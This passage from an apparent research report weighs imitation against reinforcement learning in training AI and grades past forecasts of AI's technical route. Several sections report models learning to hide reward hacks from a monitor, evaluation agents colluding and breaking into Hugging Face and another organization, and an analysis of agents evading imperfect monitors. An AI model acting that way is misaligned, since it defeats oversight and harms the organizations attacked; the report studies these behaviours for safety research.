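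These percentages measure different things. Suppose, as a rough guide, that the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the telltale features. Then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 silent and 89 open, there would be 126 at the end, 46 silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by about a tenth. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a 61% improvement while the model was hacking more.

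In a comparable Google run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is a good explanation for the change. The two runs were alike in design, so capability was probably similar, but Google compared them by what the grader could see and did not match the models on a test score. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

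Both runs would count as "reinforcement learning with written reasoning", so a route forecast at that level of detail would have been right about both but would not have distinguished the run that taught a model to hide its hacks.

### What the model read before

The experiments described so far change the reward. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead changed the text that a model learns to predict. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material in a stage called midtraining. One model received ordinary text, and another received text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more received ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and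 well in the other's.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in scenarios taken from articles on AI safety, but not those in scenarios taken from textbooks.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
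|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and the benefit carried over to scenarios the documents had not covered. Adding bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over to such scenarios.

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples also did better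 than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to the behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove.

This is close to a comparison at equal capability. The models had the same size and architecture and almost the same amount of training, and the good examples lowered the average score across seven capability benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points. The study therefore shows fairly convincingly that two models with similar scores can behave very differently because of how their developers trained them. However, every model in it was trained by imitation, with some preference training on top. None went through a long stage of outcome-based RL, during which Larsen would expect the influence of early training to disappear. The models were also tested on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a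 week-long project.

Adding the good examples only in midtraining, the last tenth of the process, gave most of the benefit. This is perhaps the most practical result for planners, because a developer could do it late in a project, to an existing model.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar carry-over in older Claude models (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training it directly on cases like those in the test also improved its score there, but did not help in separate audits. The models differed in their alignment data but not in their underlying ability, so capability is unlikely to explain the results.

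RL can also reward good conduct. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce OpenAI work by Jagadeesh and colleagues that rewards traits such as truthfulness. They succeeded with GPT-OSS-20B. After 100 training steps, the model did better on subjects outside its training and on separate alignment tests, and it was harder to make it misbehave by asking it to play a malicious character. The effect was much weaker on two newer models, possibly because they had less room to improve or needed better training data. Although these experiments vary what RL rewards rather than whether it is used, and don't compare models of equal capability, they make it difficult to treat the amount of RL as a measure of risk.

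### Incidents outside the laboratory

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

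That looks a lot like the attention to graders that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3. But nobody ran the same evaluation on equally capable agents trained with less outcome-based RL, and weaker agents might have had the same motive without being able to act on it.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that the attack follows from how developers train agents. Typically an agent earns reward for completing its mission and loses some if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In a simple case, breaking the rule pays when

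p₁ − q × c > p₀

Here p₁ and p₀ are the chances of completing the mission with and without breaking the rule, q is the chance that the monitor notices a violation, c is the penalty, and a completed mission earns 1 point. If p₁ is 0.9, p₀ is 0.3 and c is 2, the agent does better by obeying only if the monitor catches more than 30% of violations. Training can teach the agent to avoid the monitor. If that lowers q below 30%, the agent does better by breaking the rule, even though the rule and the penalty have not changed. Baum adds that an agent that can tell alignment training from ordinary tasks may learn to respect safety rules only during alignment training.

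This is an analysis of incentives, not an experiment, and capability also plays an important role in it. A more capable agent will probably evade the monitor more often, which affects q. A planner who knew only that agents would soon be good at avoiding detection would already have a reason to improve monitoring. A planner who also knew the route would know that the agents had been under pressure to use that ability.

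Claude models were involved in similar incidents, including one in which a model knowingly broke into a real organization's systems to complete an evaluation task. In its alignment assessment of the incidents, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It did find that biased reasoning had decreased across successive production models, which it tentatively credits to updated environments for RL and alignment training. Anthropic also admits that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

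*We need to RL less*, a post from August 2026, blames misbehaviour on the difficulty of the training tasks. Developers get the most improvement from tasks at the edge of a model's ability, which it fails nearly every time but would solve at least once in, say, 64 attempts. The post also cites Anthropic research that found a pattern of internal activity resembling desperation in models whose tests keep failing, and linked that pattern to reward hacking. If both are right, much of RL takes place in conditions that encourage cheating. The post proposes using easier tasks that a model solves in about four attempts.

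Nobody has tested the proposal, but the arithmetic of the earlier coding example gives it some support, even if desperation plays no part. If honest attempts pass a quarter of the time, cheating rises from 2% to about 7.5% after one round. If they pass only 1.5% of the time, it rises to about 58%. Hard tasks would not have this effect if the grader reliably caught cheating, so closing loopholes might do as much good as making tasks easier.

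The main objection to training on easier tasks is that developers would lose capability, but one commenter described a case in which they would not. Suppose an easy task teaches a model a tenth as much as a hard one but adds only a hundredth as much misalignment. A developer who used ten times as many easy tasks would then get an equally capable model with a tenth of the misalignment. The commenter made these numbers up, but the example compares two ways of training at the same capability, which the larger studies rarely do.

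There are also signs that cheating can fall as models improve. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If so, a forecaster who expected cheating to rise with capability or with more RL would have been wrong.

### Can developers predict failures from the recipe?

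A forecast of the technical route to advanced AI helps safety planners only if people can predict a model's behaviour from its training method. Researchers have approached this in two ways, by looking for general laws of reinforcement learning and by trying to predict the results of particular training runs.

In Soubki and colleagues' toy model, the Price equation tracked the trait's rise and fall very closely, whether the trait was rare or common at the start. The equation also implies that training cannot select for a trait that none of the model's responses show.

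The equation alone can't forecast the effect of a training run, because it uses the factor by which training changed each response's probability, which a developer knows only afterwards. Before a run, the developer can sample responses, score them for both reward and the trait, and estimate whether the trait will increase or decrease at first. Over a long run, the correlation between reward and the trait can change, as it did in the coding example when honest work improved.

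In December 2026, Apollo Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that separately measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it in several RL set-ups. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking.

Suppose a training run has a million episodes, split evenly among its environments. With 10 environments, a habit that works in only one of them gets 100,000 episodes of practice. With 1,000 environments, it gets 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere gets a million in both cases. Suppose also that a strategy's strength is proportional to its number of practice episodes raised to some power a. With n environments, the general strategy then gains an advantage of n to the power a over each local habit. If a is one half, a general strategy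 that starts out 100 times weaker needs 10,000 environments to catch up, and one that starts out 1,000 times weaker needs a million.

That boundary is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and *Physics of RL* found a nearly straight one in its own toy model. So reward-seeking could be very rare in a pretrained model and still become dominant if the developer made RL varied enough. But this depends on how quickly each strategy improves, and nobody has measured that for a frontier model. It would still be useful for a route forecast to specify the number and variety of environments, which is much more informative than the total amount of RL.

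For *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery, before and after training. Some datasets contained flawed advice in a narrow field, some were harmless, and some mixed bad examples into ordinary training data. From the results they built over 5,000 questions about whether training a particular model on a particular dataset would make a particular failure noticeably more common. A forecaster has to give a probability before the training takes place. The five most capable models appear only in the final test, so the forecaster must use results from weaker models to predict failures in stronger ones.

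The main score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure increased than to a randomly chosen case where it did not, with ties counting as half. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5. The score depends only on how the forecaster ordered the cases, so forecasts of 2% and 1% would score the same as forecasts of 90% and 10%.

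When the researchers simply asked leading AI models for a probability, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. Asking a model to predict the effects of its own training gave results worse than chance. The researchers' own system reached 0.801, so it would order about four pairs in five correctly. It combines four numbers in a simple statistical model:

- how often this kind of failure appeared in earlier training runs
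- how consistently the dataset pushes towards this failure, as judged by an AI that reads it
- how strongly the dataset pushes towards whichever failure it encourages most
- how often the model already showed the failure before training

The third number is the most important. A dataset that strongly encourages one kind of bad behaviour tends to produce others. Differences between datasets also explained more of the results than differences between models or kinds of failure. In these experiments, then, knowing the training data was more useful for predicting misbehaviour than knowing which model was trained, including how capable it was. This is partly because the researchers wrote many of the datasets to cause failures.

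With an AUROC of 0.801, the system is not accurate enough to replace testing. It got about 70% right on a set of cases split evenly between the two outcomes. Chen and colleagues also used the system to remove suspicious examples from a real training set. Models trained on the filtered data usually did better on multiple-choice questions but showed little benefit in a more realistic audit of their conversations.

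The larger limitation is that all the questions concern supervised fine-tuning, where a forecaster can read the dataset before training. For RL, a forecaster would have to read the tasks and the grader's code, then guess which strategies the model will discover. The laws of trait selection might help with predicting the strategies, but nobody has yet combined the two approaches and tested them on a large RL run.

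### Comparing routes at equal capability

None of these studies compares imitation with outcome-based RL in models of equal capability. Tice and colleagues come closest to matching capability, but they compare two kinds of imitation. Golechha and colleagues have the best control for a flawed grader, but both of their models went through RL. The o3 study examines the right kind of training, but its models differ in capability.

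A direct comparison of training methods would start with two copies of one pretrained model. Researchers would train one to imitate recorded work and the other with outcome-based RL. They would stop when both reached the same score on new tasks, with reviewers counting every cheat as a failure. They would then give both copies opportunities to cheat, deceive a supervisor or switch off a monitor. If the copies behaved alike, that would be good evidence that safety planning can be based on capability alone, without predicting the training method. To find out whether any difference came from RL itself or from loopholes in the grader, they would need to train a third copy by RL with those loopholes closed.

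The hard part is finding suitable recorded work for the imitator to learn from. If it comes from a model that has been through RL, the imitator may copy that model's cheating, and the comparison will show little difference. Recordings of human experts avoid this problem, but they are expensive for long tasks, and the imitator may never reach the RL copy's score. In that case, researchers could compare the imitator with an earlier, lower-scoring version of the RL copy. The result might not hold for more capable agents, which are better at finding loopholes and avoiding monitors.

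The experiment would be affordable with small models, and they would be enough to test the proposal about easier tasks. But the Olmo and GPT-OSS models responded very differently to the same training, so a result from one small model would be weak evidence about a frontier system. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment across several model families and sizes, and check whether the difference between routes grows or shrinks as models become more capable.

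## How much do current models owe to imitation and how much to reinforcement learning?

Current frontier models are mixtures of Systems I and R. Knowing the current mixture would help forecast how it will change, but researchers disagree about what it is. Developers publish little, and the answer depends heavily on whether "how much" refers to computing power, information or ability.

### Byrnes's case for imitation

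In July 2026 Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who wrote *Foom & Doom 2*, argued that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation, meaning pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Byrnes accepts that outcome-based RL makes a big practical difference, but thinks imitation contributes far more.

One way to compare them is to count how many times each stage doubles the chance that a model completes some task:

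bits of selection = log₂(chance after / chance before)

Suppose a network with random weights has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of solving a task, imitation raises it to 0.1%, and RL then raises it to 90%. Imitation contributes about 322 bits and RL about 10, but in percentage points imitation adds 0.1 and RL adds 89.9. Both calculations are correct. Bits are better for explaining where the model's knowledge came from, and percentage points are better for explaining why anyone would pay to use it.

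Byrnes also argues that if RL had transformed these models, their chains of thought should have drifted towards gibberish, because a reward for the final result gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning readable. The reasoning is sometimes odd, but people can still mostly read it. Some readers replied that a model could learn new strategies and still describe them in ordinary words, as a chess master does. Byrnes agreed that this is possible for some changes but not for a complete transformation, since a teenager who spends years becoming a research mathematician ends up writing notes their younger self could not have followed.

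Developers still buy examples for models to imitate. According to a June 2026 post from the Dwarkesh Podcast, teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers and explain their reasoning, and the industry that employs them earns billions of dollars a year. Developers also spend heavily on RL. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on RL environments, the tasks models practise on and the graders that score them.

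### What a pass or a fail can teach

Byrnes's most quantitative argument concerns information. If a grader only passes or fails each attempt, and the model passes a fraction p of the time, the result carries on average at most

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

An attempt graded only as pass or fail yields an average of 1 bit of information when the pass rate is 50%, about 0.47 bits when it is 10%, and about 0.01 bits when it is 0.1%. At a 10% pass rate, an attempt of 10,000 tokens yields about 0.00005 bits per token. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, so if each correction is worth one bit, it supplies about 21,000 times as much information per token. A developer who processed equal numbers of tokens in the two stages would get about 0.005% of the information from RL.

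Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, made a similar calculation in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that pretraining supplies up to 16 bits of information per token early on and about 3 bits per token for most of the run. Long agentic tasks may take a million tokens per attempt, so Ord estimates that RL supplies between a thousand and a million times less information than pretraining for the same computation.

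Ord stresses that these are upper limits on what a model could learn. A grader that gives partial credit could raise the limit for RL, and developers have also found ways around it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training a coding model on attempts up to hundreds of thousands of tokens long, where the final reward barely indicates which step went wrong. When the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a hint listing the available tools, records how the hint changes the model's token probabilities, and trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint. This gives the model a detailed correction at the point of the mistake. Cursor calls this RL, but the correction works much like imitation, and the 0.47-bit limit doesn't apply to it.

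A more basic objection is that a few bits can matter a great deal. One reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that a complete RL algorithm fits into about 500 lines of Python, while much of the information in pretraining goes to facts such as which pastry a bakery is known for. Goals and general ways of reasoning may be as compact as the algorithm. In the earlier coding example, raising a model's rate of cheating from 2% of attempts to 95% amounted to only about 5.6 bits of selection (log₂ 47.5).

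Byrnes largely accepted this, but replied that pretraining supplies goals as well as facts. A pretrained model might continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once the model has tools, that continuation can become an action. The information count is therefore good evidence about where a model's knowledge came from, but very weak evidence about where its goals came from.

### Why RL works so well anyway

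RL can take a model from barely managing a task to completing it nearly every time in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, which is surprising if it conveys so little information. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, explains this in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) by arguing that most of what pretraining teaches has no bearing on any particular task, while the reward in RL depends only on success. For example, a model that learns to predict a worked solution has to learn its phrasing along with its logic, even though few individual words decide whether the answer is right.

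Millidge supports this by comparing RL with training a model to imitate its own successful attempts. Imitation gives a correction on every token, so judging by the amount of information alone, it should easily beat RL. Millidge reports that it does worse, and concludes that the objective makes the difference. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the objective, since RL can also learn from failed attempts, which this kind of imitation discards.

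On this account, RL can change a model only slightly, though very precisely. It could not teach a model a language from scratch, and a model learns almost nothing from tasks it always fails. Developers therefore midtrain the model first on examples that resemble the RL tasks, so that some of its attempts succeed. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes a related pattern at Cursor, where models that better predicted their further pretraining data also did better after RL.

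Millidge returned to the subject in September in the podcast *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). According to Zhang's Chinese-language report *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Millidge by then thought that midtraining on large amounts of synthetic reasoning took a model 80% of the way to where it ends up after RL.

The 80% figure seems to favour Byrnes, but that depends on where the synthetic reasoning came from. Byrnes counts imitating the reasoning of another company's RL-trained model as RL, so by that rule some of the 80% may count as RL.

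### Ord on the cost of scaling RL

Ord has also argued that RL improves performance slowly as developers add computing power. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published two graphs of scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much computation to answer the questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The gain from RL was roughly half as large, so going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take about 10,000 times as much training computation.

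Other estimates suggest that 1,000 times more inference compute improves performance about as much as 100 times more pretraining compute, which was roughly the increase from one numbered GPT model to the next. RL compute needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference compute for the same gain, so Ord estimates that this improvement would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

At first, developers could still improve models with RL at little extra cost because they had used so little of it. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost of training by about 9%. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times as large. In October 2025, Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point and that cheap gains from RL were nearly over.

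In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, Ord tried to separate the improvement due to RL itself from the improvement due to longer reasoning. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with an earlier Sonnet that Ord assumed was its starting point. Ord drew a line through the newer model's scores at different lengths of reasoning, then read off its score at the length the older model used. The difference between that score and the older model's score is the direct gain from RL.

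| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Longer reasoning's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

RL deserves credit for more of the model's capability than the 18% in the first row. As Ord notes, RL taught the model to make productive use of reasoning up to 30 times as long, so it also deserves credit for much of the gain from longer reasoning. Ord's division is useful for working out costs, because the company pays for training once and for long reasoning every time someone asks a question.

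Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that RL works largely by making longer reasoning useful, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its graphs, and Ord had to read the slopes from a handful of points. In separate, much smaller experiments, a better RL algorithm more than doubled the slope. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability level falls 5- to 10-fold a year. *DeepSearch* (2025) has evidence for both sides. In small models trained on mathematics, training for longer brought shrinking returns, but a more systematic search for solutions used computation more efficiently.

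METR's time horizons have kept doubling every few months since Ord wrote, so any slowdown in the returns to RL has not visibly slowed capability gains. Better algorithms or stronger pretrained models could explain these gains as easily as more RL. The role of longer reasoning may also have changed. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, describes recent models whose performance keeps improving when they use more computation on a task than they used on any task in training.

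### Does RL create new abilities?

Yue and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after RL. If a model could solve a problem after RL, it could usually solve it before RL too, within about a thousand attempts. This suggests that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do.

The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

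where p is the chance on each attempt. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts therefore has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000, even though nobody would call it competent. With so many attempts, a model may also hit on a numerical answer by luck.

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reached the opposite conclusion with ProRL, a method for running RL for much longer. They reported that their trained models solved problems that the original model failed no matter how many times it tried, and that RL can discover solution paths the original model lacked. Byrnes doubts that they proved this. Their graphs stop at 256 attempts, and a model that can do every part of a long problem may still fail to solve the whole.

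Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of getting them all right is 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion, so researchers would see only failures in any feasible number of attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the time, even though the original model could already do each step occasionally.

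Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. The model has learned no new step, but as one of Byrnes's readers observed, mathematical discoveries often consist largely of familiar ideas in a new arrangement. The definition hardly matters for safety testing, because testers who sampled the original model 1,000 times, found no success and concluded that it lacked a dangerous ability would be badly wrong about the model after RL.

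Venhoff and colleagues examined models' internals and concluded that RL mainly teaches them when to use reasoning methods they already have, such as backtracking. In their results, models learned new methods by imitating another model's reasoning. The 20-step example fits this conclusion, and *Select and Improve* also supports it. But these studies used open models and older training recipes, and Byrnes warns against relying on them too heavily for current frontier systems. *Position: RL Should Be Used to Adjust Foundation Models, NOT Abused* (2026) takes a similar view of current practice but doesn't rule out that RL could create abilities. It recommends comparisons that use equal computing power and control for what models had already learned through imitation.

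### What share of computing power goes to RL?

The few published figures on how much computing power goes to RL vary widely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 GPU hours for supervised fine-tuning and RL together, out of 2.788 million for all of training, or less than 0.2%. xAI said it had used ten times as much computing power on RL for Grok 4, released in July 2025, as it had for Grok 3 (Palazzolo, *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*). Ord reads a chart from the Grok 4 launch as suggesting that RL used about as much computing power as pretraining. In October 2025, Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point.

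Smaller developers disclose more, but their figures are hard to compare because they often start from someone else's pretrained model. Digital Applied reports that Cursor used more computing power on the later training of Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain its base model. For Composer 2.5, Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* cites a launch graphic attributing about 85% of total computing power to Cursor's own training. Neither figure isolates RL, and the 85% seems to include further pretraining. By contrast, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) records 763 of about 53,000 processor-hours, or 1.4%, for its released RL run, excluding tests and discarded runs.

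There are only guesses about RL's share of training at the leading companies in 2026. Byrnes vaguely remembered hearing that RL took more than 50% of training computation, then changed the figure to 20% after a reader mentioned a lower estimate. The reader got that estimate from an AI model, which based it on public models and hints about private ones. Neither number is reliable enough for planning.

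Both guesses could be true of the same training run. In RL, a model has to generate its attempts token by token, which uses processors less efficiently than pretraining does. If RL accounted for 20% of the arithmetic operations but ran at a fifth of pretraining's efficiency, it would take up about 56% of the processor time.

It is clearer that RL's share of training is growing than how large that share is. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe the leading companies as focused on scaling up RL. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, compares the resources needed for a complete post-training programme with those that pretraining needed in early 2023. Experiments with small chess models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggest that RL should get a larger share as budgets grow. But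 the share need not keep rising. In the mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for RL rises at first and then falls, and pretraining always gets the most.

We could know RL's exact share of training spending and still not know how much it contributes to a model's ability. A sensible developer moves money between pretraining and RL until the last dollar spent on each adds equal value. With an 80–20 split, an extra dollar would therefore be about equally valuable in either stage, but pretraining need not have produced 80% of the model's ability.

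### What a planner can know about the present mix

A planner can safely assume that a frontier language model learned most of its knowledge by imitation, and that RL had a large effect on what it can reliably do with that knowledge, especially in long tasks. Outsiders can't determine RL's share of training compute to within a factor of two or three, or how far RL has changed a model's goals. The experiments on reward hacking suggest that RL's effect on goals depends heavily on what the graders reward.

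Developers could answer more useful questions without revealing their total budgets. They know how often their models pass the training tasks, how long the attempts are, how varied the environments are, and whether the imitation examples came from people or from models already trained with RL.

The lack of data also makes some forecasts of the technical route impossible to grade. One example is the prediction that RL will use more than half of training computation by 2028. The forecaster would have to say whether computation means arithmetic operations or processor time, and whether it includes failed experiments. The second choice matters because Epoch AI found that final training runs took up only a minority of research computing at the three companies it compared. The forecaster would also need a rule for methods such as the one in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026),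 which can mix examples for imitation into the RL updates. Even then, nobody could grade the forecast unless a leading company published the number.

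## Which forecasts named a single technical route, and how did they do?

Nobody can grade a prediction about RL's share of computing power while developers keep the figures private, but many older forecasts named a method that anyone can look for. Five questions help to grade them:

1. Did the forecaster commit to a mechanism, specifically enough to turn out wrong?
2. Did developers go on to use it?
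3. Did it arrive roughly when the forecaster expected?
4. Did it work for the reasons the forecaster gave?
5. Would a safety researcher who believed the forecast have worked on the right problems?

We ask about a forecast's reasons because it can be right by luck. Someone who picked neural networks in 2010 because brains contain neurons named the right method, but we have little reason to trust their next prediction. For safety planners, what matters most is whether a forecast pointed to the right problems, which it can do even if it gets details of the method wrong.

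### What 170 experts expected

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 experts when AI would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". As Müller and Bostrom report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, they first asked which research approaches might contribute most. Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked, and these ten were the most popular:

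| Approach | Respondents who ticked it (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Cognitive architectures that integrate many abilities | 42% |
| Algorithms learned from neuroscience | 42% |
| Neural networks | 40% |
| Faster hardware | 37% |
| Large datasets | 36% |
| Systems with a body | 35% |
| Methods nobody knows yet | 33% |
| Brain emulation | 29% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29% |

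Today's models came from combining neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets. Between 35% and 40% of respondents ticked each of these. If those choices were independent, only about 5% ticked all three, though the real figure was probably higher because people who favor neural networks tend to favor large datasets too. The average respondent ticked nearly five boxes, so ticking a correct one showed only a weak commitment to it. The list didn't include reinforcement learning or training a model to predict text.

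Müller and Bostrom didn't attach much importance to the options. They included the question partly to make people think about what the goal involves before naming a date. They also checked whether people who favoured particular approaches gave different dates, and found no relevant correlation. The median respondent put even odds on human-level AI by 2040, apparently without basing that date on any route. Some answers are also hard to reconcile, since 17.8% ticked the statement that no method would ever contribute, but only 4.1% answered "never" when asked for the year by which the odds would be even.

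### Brain emulations and AI services

The groups of experts differed significantly on only one option, brain emulation. Of the respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46% ticked it, while none of those from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers did.

The economist Robin Hanson based his book *The Age of Em* (2016) on the premise that emulations would come first. An emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, copied from a detailed scan, so its makers need not understand how the brain thinks. In the Scientific American interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson says this requires cheap computers, sufficiently detailed brain scans, and models of how each kind of brain cell processes signals. He expected all three to be good enough "within roughly a century".

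Most of that century is still to come, so we can't yet say the date was wrong. But Hanson also predicted that ems would arrive before ordinary AI reached human level, even if ems took much longer than expected, because at past rates of progress ordinary AI would need two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. Hanson had seen impressive demonstrations before and doubted that the latest ones meant anything different. The predicted order has done very badly. AI systems now finish programming tasks that take a person a working week, and nobody has emulated a human brain. An em would start out with human motives, so a planner who accepted Hanson's order would have had little reason to study what an AI learns from a reward function.

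Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disputed a different assumption, that advanced AI would be a single agent with its own goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described a growing collection of AI services, each of which performs a task such as translation. Developers would automate AI research one task at a time, until the collection could supply almost any service, including developing new ones. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and one chapter is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value".

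It's hard to say how much of this was a prediction. In his workshop slides from the same month, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) labelled the idea "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". If developers build general agents anyway, the descriptive part was wrong, but the prescriptive part was only advice they ignored.

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month later. Drexler had expected specialized systems to provide different services, but within a few years a single language model could translate, summarize, answer medical questions and write code. Four years after the report, Drexler thought its abstract picture still fitted quite well, but admitted that the technology had diverged far from expectations and that general agents might be easier to build than the report assumed. The prediction about AI research has held up better, since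 developers are automating that research piece by piece.

Drexler also argued that RL does not automatically produce a system that seeks reward, because the reward only adjusts the model during training and need not become the trained model's goal. The evidence is still divided, with conflicting results from o3 and Olmo 3.

### Existing methods, scaled up

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later helped develop RLHF, urged safety researchers to prepare for "prosaic" AGI. He meant AGI that developers would build with methods much like those they already had, such as neural networks trained by imitation and RL, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

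Christiano presented this as a possibility worth preparing for, so a deep new discovery would not have proved him wrong. That made it a weak forecast, but it was still excellent guidance, because researchers could start at once, using systems they could already train, and something close to the prosaic case came about. The transformer, which arrived a year later, was arguably a new idea, but it didn't explain how intelligence works, and developers still trained it by imitation and RL.

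The same year, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that developers would not settle for tools, meaning AI systems that give answers and leave people to act on them. Gwern expected agents, which act on their own, to prevail for two reasons. Waiting for a person to approve each step is slow and expensive, so companies with autonomous systems would outcompete the others. An agent can also learn which actions improve its own thinking, such as what to look up and how long to work on a problem, so it would become more intelligent than a tool.

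Developers did turn their chatbots into agents, and Gwern's commercial reason for expecting this seems right. The argument about intelligence took longer to apply, because the first agents built on language models got their abilities mostly from learning to predict text, and programmers added software that let them act. RL later taught models to use long reasoning and tools well, which is close to what Gwern had described.

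In 2020, after OpenAI released GPT-3, Gwern set out the scaling hypothesis, which holds that a simple network design, given enough data and computing power, will develop increasingly sophisticated abilities because they help it predict the data. A large model soon learns spelling and grammar. After that, it can improve only on harder passages, such as the last line of a proof or the name of the murderer in a detective story, where a good prediction depends on following what came before.

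The 2020 essay made a real commitment, because many researchers at the time expected larger language models to stop improving soon. It described the next few years well but was less informative about the outcome-based RL that followed. Someone who had read only that essay might have prepared for a very good predictor of text, without expecting developers to train that predictor to act. Reading both forecasts would have led them to expect that training, which is roughly what happened.

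### Would imitation be enough?

People who expected language models to lead to advanced AI still disagreed about how capable imitation alone could make them. In a 2024 online exchange, one participant gave a probability of over 90% that imitation with light reinforcement learning (RL) would be enough to make human workers obsolete. The estimate assumed that developers would add human-readable aids, such as chains of thought, external tools and voting among several answers, and that companies would be cautious and not race. The participant concluded that the dangers of heavy RL would matter much less, because AI systems built this safer way could automate safety research first.

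The other participant pointed to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft. It began by imitating human games but needed a massive amount of RL to get near the best players. The reply was that AlphaStar had much less human data than a language model, and a much clearer reward. The sceptic accepted that language models were probably better evidence, and guessed that RL on code was then worth only about as much as doubling or tripling a model's computing power.

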